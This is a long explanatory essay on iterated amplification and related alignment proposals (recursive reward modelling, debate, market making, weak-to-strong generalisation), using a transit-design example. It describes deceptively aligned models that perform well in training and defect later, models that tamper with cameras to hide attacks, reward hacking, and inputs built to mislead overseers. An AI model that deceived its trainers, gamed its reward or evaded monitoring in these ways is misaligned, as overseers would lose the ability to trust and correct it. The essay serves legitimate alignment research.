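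*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal note published online, describes a system called MAKER that completed a million steps without error by voting among repeated samples. According to the note, a program could verify those steps exactly. It also argues that weaker checks can correct errors if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones and don't all fail together. For judgements about a transit design, the second condition is harder to meet than the first.

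### Reliability amplification

These calculations concern wrong answers, but Christiano also wanted to reduce the chance that a worker stops trying to help. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification means combining workers so that the group fails far less often than any one of them, perhaps on one day in a billion.

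His scheme uses three copies, which discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has a chance ε of having gone bad, the chance that at least two have is about 3ε². When ε is one in a million, that is three in a trillion.

A single bad copy is much more likely, with a probability of about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the chance of failure would be about ε, the same as for one copy. All the benefit comes from the two good copies recognising the bad proposal. If they let it through one time in 30 instead of one in three, the group fails a tenth as often as one copy.

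Christiano lists several ways in which this could fail:

- **Many good answers.** Suppose that 99 of 100 possible answers are good, and each copy picks one at random. If the good copies can't agree on an answer or recognise the bad one, the chance of failure stays at 1 percent.
- **Plans with many steps.** If the group adopts one copy's plan, the others may not understand it well enough to continue when that copy fails. They need a shared plan.
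- **Unequal ability.** A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others can influence the result even when they outvote it.
- **Less time.** Copies that have to discuss and criticise proposals have less time to think about the question.

The lost time means that reliability costs capability. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the group's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. A round of reliability amplification takes away Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two makes progress if

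Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

As a hypothetical example, each round of capability amplification might raise the group's capability by 10 points and make failures five times as likely, while each round of reliability amplification lowers capability by 4 points. If a round of reliability amplification cuts failures to a thirtieth, about half a round offsets the failures added by one round of capability amplification, for a net gain of roughly 8 points. If it only halves failures, offsetting them takes 2.3 rounds, and the net gain is less than one point. When all copies share the same errors, another round may not reduce failures at all.

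### Inputs that mislead every copy

Voting does not protect against an input that reliably misleads people. If an argument persuades one worker to sabotage the project, it will also persuade ten copies of that worker. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Security amplification means combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

His approach is to let no worker see the whole input. A long, manipulative argument would reach the workers only in pieces, and he hopes that the pieces would be too simple to mislead anyone. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines simplicity by imagining a person who picks questions at random by many sensible methods. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is

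k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Suppose the simplest attack on a worker has a complexity of 40 bits. If the group can split every question into pieces below 40 bits, no worker will meet an attack. Misleading the group then requires a more complex input, and further rounds should raise the required complexity again.

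A subquestion is simpler than the original question if many other questions also lead to it. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half of the random picks are subquestions of other randomly picked questions, each of which has N of them. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that lead to Q′, then

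µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

So Q′ is simpler than the original question as long as the original makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions, that limit is 1/32, so someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original question. Each split therefore has to discard about 5 bits of information. Dai argues that this lost information is the context a worker needs to be helpful.

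Researchers could test whether simple questions are safe by searching for attacks. Christiano estimates that one person trying a question every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to try 100 million questions. He expects that looking for likely attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as picking questions at random, which would shorten the work to between three weeks and five years.

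Christiano did not think his measure of complexity was the right one, and later added that splitting up the input can't provide security by itself. One possible obstacle is an argument that convinces a worker, then convinces a second worker who reviews a summary of the first worker's reasoning, and so on at every level. No number of rounds would remove this obstacle. Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and was unsure whether people should reject an argument that survived so much review.

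Christiano gave Langlois $3,000 for raising a different problem. A group that can answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, as many simple pieces of software can by accident. An attacker could therefore write an input that makes the workers run a program the attacker chose, even though each worker handles only a harmless fragment. Attackers already take over ordinary software in a similar way, by stringing together pieces of its own code. No single worker is misled, so checking each worker's responses would not reveal the attack. Saunders added that workers who see less may also find it harder to notice and avoid such inputs, so a limit that makes each worker safer could make the group easier to attack.

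## Whether training on the combined system's answers preserves alignment

Even if the combined system is aligned and hard to mislead, it is too slow for most uses, so people will mostly use the distilled model. The fourth premise is that this model is also aligned. But the model learns from questions and answers, which do not determine its aims.

Hubinger divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that tried to do what the training rewards. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that tries to do that. Even if the combined system's answers were a perfect objective, the model trained on them could still pursue something else.

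### What good examples leave open

Suppose a city trains a model on 10,000 questions about tram routes, and in every one the cheapest route to run is also the one residents like best. A model that aims for low cost and a model that aims to please residents would both match every label, so the city can't use the labels to tell which aim its model learned. The two models first give different answers for a district where residents dislike the cheapest route because it runs past their bedroom windows. The city could add that district to the training questions, but other pairs of aims would still lead to the same answers on everything in the larger set.

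Deceptive alignment is a worse version of this. The model has a goal unrelated to trams, and it has worked out that training will change it if it answers badly. It therefore answers well during training and may stop once people start using it. Better labels would not expose such a model, because its answers match them all.

Labels constrain a model more than rewards do. Imitation training penalises any difference from the combined system's answer. A reward measures only how good an answer looked, so two answers with the same score count as equal even if one contains something harmful that the judge missed.

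### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Here X is a property of the output, not the model called X in earlier sections. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can run the program on many scrambled cubes and score it by how often it succeeds and how many steps it takes. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, without changing its score. It is much harder to check that nothing else went into the program's design than to check that it solves the cube.

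Before training, a careful developer has to solve a new problem that a careless one can skip by training on the easy test straight away. Yudkowsky thinks difficulties like this could easily add two years to developing a safe system.

Christiano describes the problem a little differently. He says that reinforcement learning optimises a model only for a goal X, but the resulting model may itself be optimising for some other goal Y, in which case its actions serve both.

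Exact imitation would avoid these problems. If a model writes exactly the program a trustworthy programmer would have written, that program contains a hidden transmitter only if the programmer would have put one there. Yudkowsky considers this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, and he would trust exact copies of Christiano with a great deal of power.

### Copies that are not exact

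Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to get exact copies, because he thinks imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that imitates the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder to build than one that beats him. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that imitated people perfectly would need all their abilities on top of its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive. Developers would then need a superhuman AI they had no reason to trust before they could start making one they could trust.

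A weaker AI could make imperfect copies. How safe they are depends on what kind of imperfection they have:

| What people know about the copy | Does this rule out a hidden Y? |
|---|---|
| It behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points | Fairly well |
| Its outputs are numerically close to his | Not if something clever chooses the small differences |
| Nobody can tell it from a human | Not for any Y that people can't detect |

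The first row would be reassuring, but no training method is known to produce errors of only that kind.

From the second round on, the model imitates a system that is itself made of imperfect copies. Yudkowsky writes D for the amount of imperfection a scheme can tolerate, and calls the two kinds of copy D-imitations and DD-imitations. He would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

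- Developers can build AIs that learn both kinds of copy before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the errors.
- Many copies together are capable enough to change the world's situation decisively, in a way that lets the alignment of the parts govern the whole. Copying the group must preserve this too.
- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the copying faithfully, or get faithful copies out of many AIs that they don't trust.

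He asks why anyone who could meet the first half of the last condition would need the rest of the scheme, since the same method should align a powerful AI directly. The second half would have to work with about a hundred trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

Christiano had once suggested a way to use AIs that nobody trusts. Developers would train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully, and would consult a real person where the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky imagines a dishonest predictor that corrupts one message in a million. It has to take a millionth of its probability away from the messages people really send, so each real sample counts against it by only that fraction. Compared with an honest predictor, its odds after n samples are

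(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

This falls to one in a thousand after about 7 million samples. If each sample takes a person a day, that is roughly 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few samples for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about the whole idea by then, partly because a million predictors might be too few.

He also conceded that perfect imitation is not plausible, and said he does not rely on it. He expects the copies to make many mistakes, which would be tolerable as long as none of them involves optimising for something harmful. To rule out that kind of mistake, he relies on an overseer that understands why the model acted as it did and on training that guards against the worst case. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach. He adds that other approaches to alignment face the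 same difficulties. That may be a good reason to keep working on this one, but it is not evidence that the fourth premise is true.

### Overseeing a model that knows something you don't

Christiano's first remedy is informed oversight, in which the overseer can work out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is. The overseer would be the combined system, which is more capable than the model it is training.

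Being more capable than an agent isn't enough to oversee it, as a puzzle in Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows. Agent A outputs a string of bits that it either picked at random or computed from a hidden input with a function O. Agent B, the overseer, can't tell which from the string alone. B could find out by examining A's thought processes, but would then have to understand how A is built.

Christiano gives the practical example of a person who wants an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. Training then favours actions that lead the person to believe all is well, including disabling whatever would have detected an attack. The model may have learned to do this through a vast number of small adjustments to its parameters. The overseer can study the same training data but is not guaranteed to find the same patterns.

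An overseer might approve only of actions it understands. But it would then reject actions that are good for reasons too complicated for it to follow, and its developer would fall behind less strict competitors. The rule is also unclear, since every action has some consequences that nobody foresees. Another option is to approve of whatever has worked before. A reader of Christiano's work pointed out that this gets people into trouble even without AI. For example, a network manager may keep repeating a measure that stopped the alarms, when it stopped them only by breaking the alarm system.

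Christiano also raised the possibility of making the model explain itself and rewarding it for the overseer's approval plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. But Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the approval. Suppose a flawed tram plan earns 9 points for approval and 1 for a vague explanation, while the same plan with a frank explanation earns 3 and 5. The vague version scores higher, 10 points to 8. Doubling the weight on explanations puts the frank version ahead, 13 to 11, but someone still has to measure how informative an explanation is without knowing what the model left out.

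Christiano's preferred version gives the explaining model access to the inner workings of the acting model, for example by having the two share most of their internal numbers. An easier option is to read the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, but this helps only if the written reasoning includes whatever affected the answer.

### How much an overseer must know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer that no smaller computation can fool. This makes precise the hope that HCH can learn at least as much from any computation as the computation contains, which the Ramanujan example called into question. He believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

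He starts by attributing beliefs to a computation C in every reasonable way. For instance, if one assumes a chess program is trying to win, its moves show which positions it takes to be good. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say it knows the number is prime.

The overseer then has to be better informed than C under all of these readings. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² those attributed to C, and 𝔼 those of an outside observer. The overseer's expectations dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity V and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

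𝔼[V | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[V] | Φ]

The overseer dominates C if an observer who learns the beliefs of both still trusts the overseer's. Suppose the overseer estimates a 70 percent chance that a tram line will exceed its budget, and C estimates 40 percent. If the overseer dominates C, an observer who hears both estimates settles on 70 percent. If the observer would move to 60 percent instead, C's estimate must reflect something the overseer missed. An overseer is universal if it can dominate every computation, and Christiano hopes to achieve this with an overseer only slightly more powerful than C. With such an overseer, the observer has no reason to expect any plan by C to trick the overseer.

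This is hard to achieve when C has searched through many programs and kept one because it predicts well. The program's beliefs are backed by evidence, so the overseer can't dismiss them just because it doesn't understand them. If the program works by deduction from a few axioms, HCH may be able to reach the same beliefs by checking that the axioms explain the data and then following the deductions. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH has to infer what the people in the room are doing from the positions of the atoms. Christiano offers only a sketch of a solution, which is to search for hypotheses that connect the two levels.

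Whether an overseer counts as universal also depends on who is judging, because an observer who knows a fact the overseer lacks can't regard the overseer as universal. In low-bandwidth oversight, workers see only a few words at a time, so they don't count as universal to anyone who knows things that people can apply only to longer texts. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he listed would be universal without a further mechanism.

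*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people no matter what is really happening. The model's predictions take the tampering into account, so the model has information about it that people looking at the predicted pictures don't have.

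People could train the model to answer questions about what is really going on, using cases where they already know the answer. On those cases, a model that reports what it knows gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person would conclude from the pictures. Their answers differ only when the pictures mislead, and people have no labels for those cases, so the tool that was supposed to solve the tram-route problem has the same problem itself.

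### Training against the worst case

Distillation improves a model's average performance on the training questions, while Christiano's second remedy deals with rare failures. He worries less about benign failures, in which a model makes an ordinary mistake on an unusual question, than about malign failures, in which it applies its intelligence to doing something harmful. He considers three techniques.

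In adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. Some failures will always remain. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of testing would then find 24, since a year has about 2²⁵ seconds, and a thousand years would find only ten more. If a thousand copies of the model then work for a year, that use would test the model as thoroughly as a thousand years of testing, and so would expose those ten failures.

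Verification means proving that no input makes the model behave badly. Nobody can write down what "badly" means, but a slow, trusted model of the overseer might serve as the standard. If developers had a trusted model of the person, they would also have one of the first combined system, and could carry the guarantee from each round to the next. They would still need that first trusted model. One reader also thought that verification would require consulting the slow standard far more often than training does. Christiano replied that the overhead might be modest if safe behaviour is easy to achieve compared with the rest of what the model has to learn.

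**Transparency.** Researchers look inside the model to see what it is computing. Christiano compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve alien mathematics problems. From behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that the humans always answer faithfully. If they looked inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans do so only out of fear and would stop if they saw a way to escape. Christiano is hopeful about this approach because training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a part capable of a clever betrayal should be visibly active on ordinary training data.

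Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the first technique in 2022. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a model proposed continuations of a text and a classifier had to reject any in which someone got hurt. People used a purpose-built tool to help them find injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. They found they could set it to be very conservative, which suits a filter because it can reject a doubtful continuation and wait for another. But a model that answers questions about a city's transport wouldn't be useful if it rejected most of its own answers.

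### Checking each new model

Hubinger combines imitation with regular inspections. Whenever a new version of the model becomes the assistant, a person working with copies of that version inspects the model in training for deceptive or catastrophic tendencies, using transparency tools and deliberate attempts to make it fail.

This ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. The model itself may still become stronger than those systems, because it has to find shortcuts that reproduce their answers with much less computation. Even a model weaker than the overseer could be hard to catch, since hiding a deception could be easier than finding one. The overseer also has to inspect the model often enough to catch deception as it begins, because a model that was already deceptive would start hiding the evidence.

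Hubinger therefore suggests testing for myopia, a simpler property that would rule deception out. A model is myopic if it chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, without regard to the output's effects. A deceptive model can't be myopic, because it answers well in order to influence its own later training. A model that isn't myopic may also give people simpler and less useful answers, because people who receive them are easier to predict.

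Another option is to make the inspection part of the training. The model then learns both to imitate the combined system and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the overseer assigns to it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the aim as dealing with models that do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input.

Christiano is wary of training against what transparency tools reveal, because many rounds of it might remove only the failures that researchers can understand. If a tool revealed a possible catastrophe and he had any doubts about his methods, he would treat it as a near miss and rethink the project. Hubinger thinks that checks may have to be part of training, because a model that is already deceptive will try to fool any later check. Both could be right, since training against a check seems safest before a model has anything to hide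 and most dangerous afterwards. But to use this distinction, a developer would need to know which stage a model had reached, and that would require having already solved most of the problem.

### A defence of imitation

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such fears are misplaced for imitation. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so it would very probably do neither.

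Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that a model able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it is dangerous. They argue that the planning part of an imitator works out what a person would plan to do, given the options a person has, and that nothing in the model carries out plans of its own.

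One objection to the idea that training would produce deceptive alignment is that the deceptive part of the model would have to believe that it lives in a computer on Earth, that training changes it, and that it will later have a chance to act. The model needs none of these beliefs to predict what people do. A much simpler picture, in which the world ends when the computation ends, would work equally well.

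Second, the deceptive part could not protect itself from being trained away. During training it only lets the imitating part of the model answer, which they point out requires no computation. Training would therefore tend to replace it with a fixed "yes" and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this objection depends on how the model is built and gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

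The second objection supports the fourth premise, because it applies whatever the model is imitating. The main argument supports it less, because it is about extinction, and a model can fail to try to do what people want without coming close to causing extinction. The main argument also relies on everyone knowing roughly how humans behave. After several rounds, the model imitates a system that no one has ever observed, so no one can say that such a system has never taken control of anything. Yudkowsky would add that "a good imitation" describes typical behaviour, while he worries about the rare output in which a small difference matters. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan far ahead as a serious danger, so their argument favours the imitation version of amplification over the approval version.

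### What happens to a trait when models train on models

These arguments concern future systems, but researchers can already measure whether a trait grows when each model learns from the one before. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each model then produced the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model given the trait.

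| What each new model learned from | Where each cycle started | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's answers to questions | The original model | Usually held steady or faded |
| Documents the previous model wrote | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Pairs in which the previous model's answer "beat" the original model's | The previous model | Often grew |
| The same kind of pairs | The original model | Rarely grew |

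In the first two rows, where the models simply imitate, whether a trait grew depended on incidental details of the set-up. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers instilled it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers in each cycle, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they repeated that run ten times with different random choices, it never grew again. With more data, traits tended to stay level, in some runs for at least 20 cycles. Where a trait did grow, the models' output usually degraded as well, and the most superstitious models ended up producing little but lucky emojis.

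The result in the third row is more worrying. Each cycle of preference training started from the previous cycle's model and moved it further from the original. The traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the models often stayed coherent, although their sentences got shorter. Starting each cycle from the original model instead removed nearly all of the growth, and Roe and colleagues suggest doing this.

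The results are encouraging for iterated amplification, within limits. With imitation, small faults did not usually grow each time one model copied another. But the scheme also needs good traits to survive, and a habit of checking with the user could fade as superstition did. The researchers also restarted their imitation runs from the original model, whereas Christiano and colleagues' 2018 training loop kept updating a single model, as in the third row. A threshold of 15 points, with 12 test questions for each trait, would miss the slow drift that could take a system out of Christiano's basin of corrigibility. The experiments used small datasets and had no person or combined system between one model and the next, so they test distillation without amplification.

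Reading the training data may not reveal which traits a model will learn from it. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Alex Cloud and others, called "subliminal learning", that a model can pick up a belief from another model's output even when the output never mentions that belief. In iterated amplification, every training answer after the first round depends partly on earlier versions of the model. A person could read all of those answers, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a trait that the first version happened to have.

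## Related proposals: reward modelling, debate and generalisation

Several proposals related to iterated amplification give the person a different job, such as judging an argument or labelling only the easy cases. The choice between two transit designs shows how much the job matters. Suppose one design is a tram line and the other a network of bus lanes, with these invented costs:

| | Tram line | Bus lanes |
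|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Maintenance per year | $40 million | $90 million |
| 30-year total, ignoring interest | $3.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 30-year total in today's money, at 6 percent interest | $2.55 billion | $2.44 billion |

The tram looks cheaper only if interest is ignored. Christiano and colleagues address this in a subquestion about how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which they split into the interest on the city's debt, what the money could earn elsewhere, and how much people care about the future for its own sake.

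With amplification, the person asks different copies of the model these questions and finds that the buses are about $110 million cheaper. Other copies estimate delays, waiting times and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The person then decides whether the tram's advantages are worth the extra money, and the model learns to give that answer. If nobody asks about interest, the model wrongly learns that the tram is cheaper.

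### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, proposes having the person judge finished work. A model Aₖ recommends one of the designs. An earlier model, Aₖ₋₁, helps the person evaluate the recommendation by summarising forecasts, checking sums or examining the inner workings of Aₖ. The person's evaluations train a reward model, which supplies the reward for Aₖ. Aₖ can then help evaluate the next model. The first model, A₁, trains on work that the person can judge alone.

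The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. In one of the group's examples, a model writes a fantasy novel, and helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these tasks.

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. In *New safety research agenda*, an online discussion of the plan, a reader asked whether it was new, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. The method is very close to approval-based amplification. It replaces the first premise of iterated amplification, that assistance improves answers, with the claim that assistance improves evaluations. The case for continued improvement rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing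 it.

Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption fails when there are few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. The transit choice is one of these cases. If Aₖ replies only "bus lanes", judging the reply is as hard as choosing a design. They would therefore also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. A helper could then find the interest calculation and test it. But OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts show that even a full explanation can take experts a long time to check.

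The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the helpers don't assess noise, Aₖ may design a system that is cheap but very loud. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to split the evaluation and another could look for what the split leaves out.

In an early experiment with Atari games, an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, and the model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. One remedy is to keep collecting human judgements during training, so that people can correct the faults the agent exploits. This helps only with faults that people, or their helpers, can notice.

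The third and fourth premises remain, in a slightly different form. If errors in Aₖ₋₁ caused only limited errors in Aₖ, and reward modelling produced aligned models, one could argue by induction that every model in the chain is aligned. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the errors stay limited. The fourth premise is harder to satisfy here than with imitation, because rewards constrain a model less than labels do.

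One advantage of keeping the reward model separate is that people can examine what the agent is trained towards without understanding how it acts. Amplification by imitation has no separate goal to inspect.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, have two models argue in front of a judge. They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better. The simplest version has five steps:

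1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model gives an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model trains to win as often as it can.

After training, a developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

In the transit case, one model answers "tram" and says that it costs $700 million less over 30 years. The other answers "bus lanes" and points out that this figure ignores interest. The first model replies that the city can borrow at 3 percent, not 6, and at that rate the tram is about $180 million cheaper. The judge only has to find out what interest rate the city pays on its debt and check one calculation. Nobody has listed every consideration, because each model picked the point that seemed most likely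 to win.

Irving and colleagues hope the judge can also learn from the exchange about the arguments the models left out. If the tram had a worse flaw than its cost, the model arguing for buses should have raised it. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end and see which player is probably better.

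| | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models produce | Answers to subquestions | A recommendation and help in judging it | Opposing answers and arguments |
| What the person does | Splits the question and combines the answers | Evaluates the recommendation | Picks the winner |
| What the new model learns from | The person's answer or score | Predictions of the person's evaluations | Wins and losses |
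| How interest rates come up | Somebody asks about them | A helper checks for them | The side they favour raises them |

Debate can work without a person who knows which subquestions to ask. Suppose a traveller has 1,000 possible destinations and can compare any two. Amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best destination. A debate needs two statements, because if the first model names anything but the best destination, the second can name a better one and win. This advantage disappears if developers also train amplification's question-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

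Debate relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumption replaces the first two premises, since a judge who can follow the refutations could reward answers that no person would have found. Whether the assumption is true depends on the judge, the subject, and whether the models can reduce a long argument to something the judge can check (see the next section).

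Debate also changes the third premise, because it does not require aligned assistants. Each model can win by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seem honest, but the two could then tell the same lie. In amplification, independent copies of the assistant answer the subquestions and do not argue against each other.

Debate has no slower team for a model to imitate, but the problem with the fourth premise remains, since a model trained to win may not have learned to be honest. Irving and colleagues also describe how training could cycle, with both models becoming honest, then losing the ability to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, until one starts lying and wins for a while.

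Another difficulty is that a debate follows a single line of argument, while the transit choice combines many considerations. One model could summarise them all and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the parts add up, as costs do. Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general, including when the parts can't just be added, such as a quiet street and a cheaper ticket.

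### Market making

In Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a person will think at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, looks for something to say that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. Unlike in debate, the models don't defend opposing answers.

Suppose the first model predicts that the person will end up 70 percent confident in the tram. The adversary explains the effect of interest, and the person's confidence falls to 40 percent. The first model is then trained to account for that argument in its predictions. If training works, the model ends up making a prediction that no argument would move the person away from, and that prediction becomes the system's answer. The training signal is the person's changed opinion, so the method needs people whose opinions end up right once they have heard the relevant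 arguments, but a person can stop changing their mind while still being wrong.

One critic argued that market making requires more of the person than debate does. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. In a debate, one model states the total and the totals of both halves, and the other picks the half whose total is wrong. After ten steps they reach a single number, which the person can check. With market making, the person has to be convinced of the whole total, which could take 1,023 additions.

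Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the first model's own predictions for the two halves. The person would then need to check only one addition, and correct answers for short lists would lead to correct answers for longer ones. The critic answered that this works only if every claim is supported by a simpler one. Otherwise the adversary could support "8 − 5 = 2" with the model's prediction that 2 + 5 is 8, and support that prediction with the model's prediction that 8 − 5 is 2.

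The same problem can occur in amplification. A person asked "What is 100 + 100?" might ask for 2 × 100, and the next person might turn that back into 100 + 100. In a debate, the opponent can point out such a circle if it is short enough to show the judge. Sums have obvious simpler cases, but it is less clear what a simpler case of "Which design suits the city?" would be.

The adversary might also mislead people with true information, for example by revealing the two largest numbers on a list and claiming to have picked them at random. A later argument could correct the mistake, but only if such an argument exists and the person has time to hear it.

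*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making between language models as an alternative to debate. Its agents can be myopic, with no view of what happened earlier, which is meant to stop them from scheming over many rounds. Myopia would not stop an agent from giving a misleading argument that is rewarded immediately.

### Learning from weak or easy labels

The proposals so far try to improve people's judgements before a model learns from them. Another approach trains on flawed or easy labels and relies on the model to generalise beyond them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. In easy-to-hard generalisation, an evaluator learns from easy problems and then supervises a model on harder ones. Both mostly do without the first three premises but depend more on the fourth, because the trained model has to be better than its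 training signal.

In the first weak-to-strong experiments, published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors. They measured how much of the possible improvement a strong model achieved:

share recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak supervisor's performance, S is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and P is its performance after training on the weak supervisor's labels. If W is 60 percent, S is 90 percent and P is 75 percent, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between W and S.

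The strong models consistently beat their supervisors but usually stayed well below S. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and the training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. That is a bad sign for the transit choice, which depends heavily on what people value.

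How well a model can go beyond its labels depends on the kind of mistakes in them. Suppose 20 percent of a city's labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the correct answer is still the best guess for every question. If all the errors come from ignoring interest, a model that learns to make the same mistake matches every label, while a model that answers correctly matches only 80 percent. More labels of the same kind would favour the model that makes the mistake.

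Easy-to-hard generalisation avoids some of these mistakes by using only labels that people can get right. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on the three easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems. The evaluators also helped models solve problems from the two hardest levels. But easy and hard algebra problems call for similar checks, and people may have no easy transit questions that resemble the hard ones as closely.

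Later work shows that some tasks need no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models on self-generated labels that were consistent with one another. On three tasks, including checking mathematical answers, this worked as well as training on correct labels. However, the method works only for concepts the model already understands clearly. The result supports the idea that training can draw out knowledge a model already has, but it doesn't show that a model will identify what a particular city wants.

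### Imitative generalisation

A model trained on passenger records from hundreds of cities may predict demand better than any planner. Amplifying the planners' reasoning might never reproduce what the model has learned, and training the model on questions planners can answer might only teach it to reply as they would.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an essay based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, proposes searching for the knowledge in a form that people can read and use. Its example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. People who don't know the breeds have to label new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. A model trained in the ordinary way may learn to label a photograph "husky" when its lower half is white.

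The method instead searches for a set of notes z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". It gives each set the score

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the notes. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely they think label yᵢ is for photograph xᵢ if the notes are true. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement, so people don't have to make every one. People then use the best notes to label the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

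Good notes have to predict the labels precisely as well as be plausible. Suppose people find the wolf description 100 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both fit the old photographs equally well, the wolf description scores higher. But if there are 100 photographs, and the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 while the wolf description gives it only 0.94, the snow rule fits about 178 times as well, which outweighs its lower plausibility.

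In the transit case, the notes might explain how passengers in other cities reacted to irregular service. Planners would use the notes to predict demand for the tram and the buses, and the model would learn from their predictions. The first premise changes because notes, rather than assistants, now improve people's answers. The fourth premise becomes easier to satisfy in one respect, because the final model trains on the same kind of question it will later answer.

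In imitative generalisation, people have to predict the labels from the notes, so notes that leave out the real pattern score badly. By contrast, a model rewarded for correct predictions and plausible explanations could give explanations that don't match how it makes its predictions.

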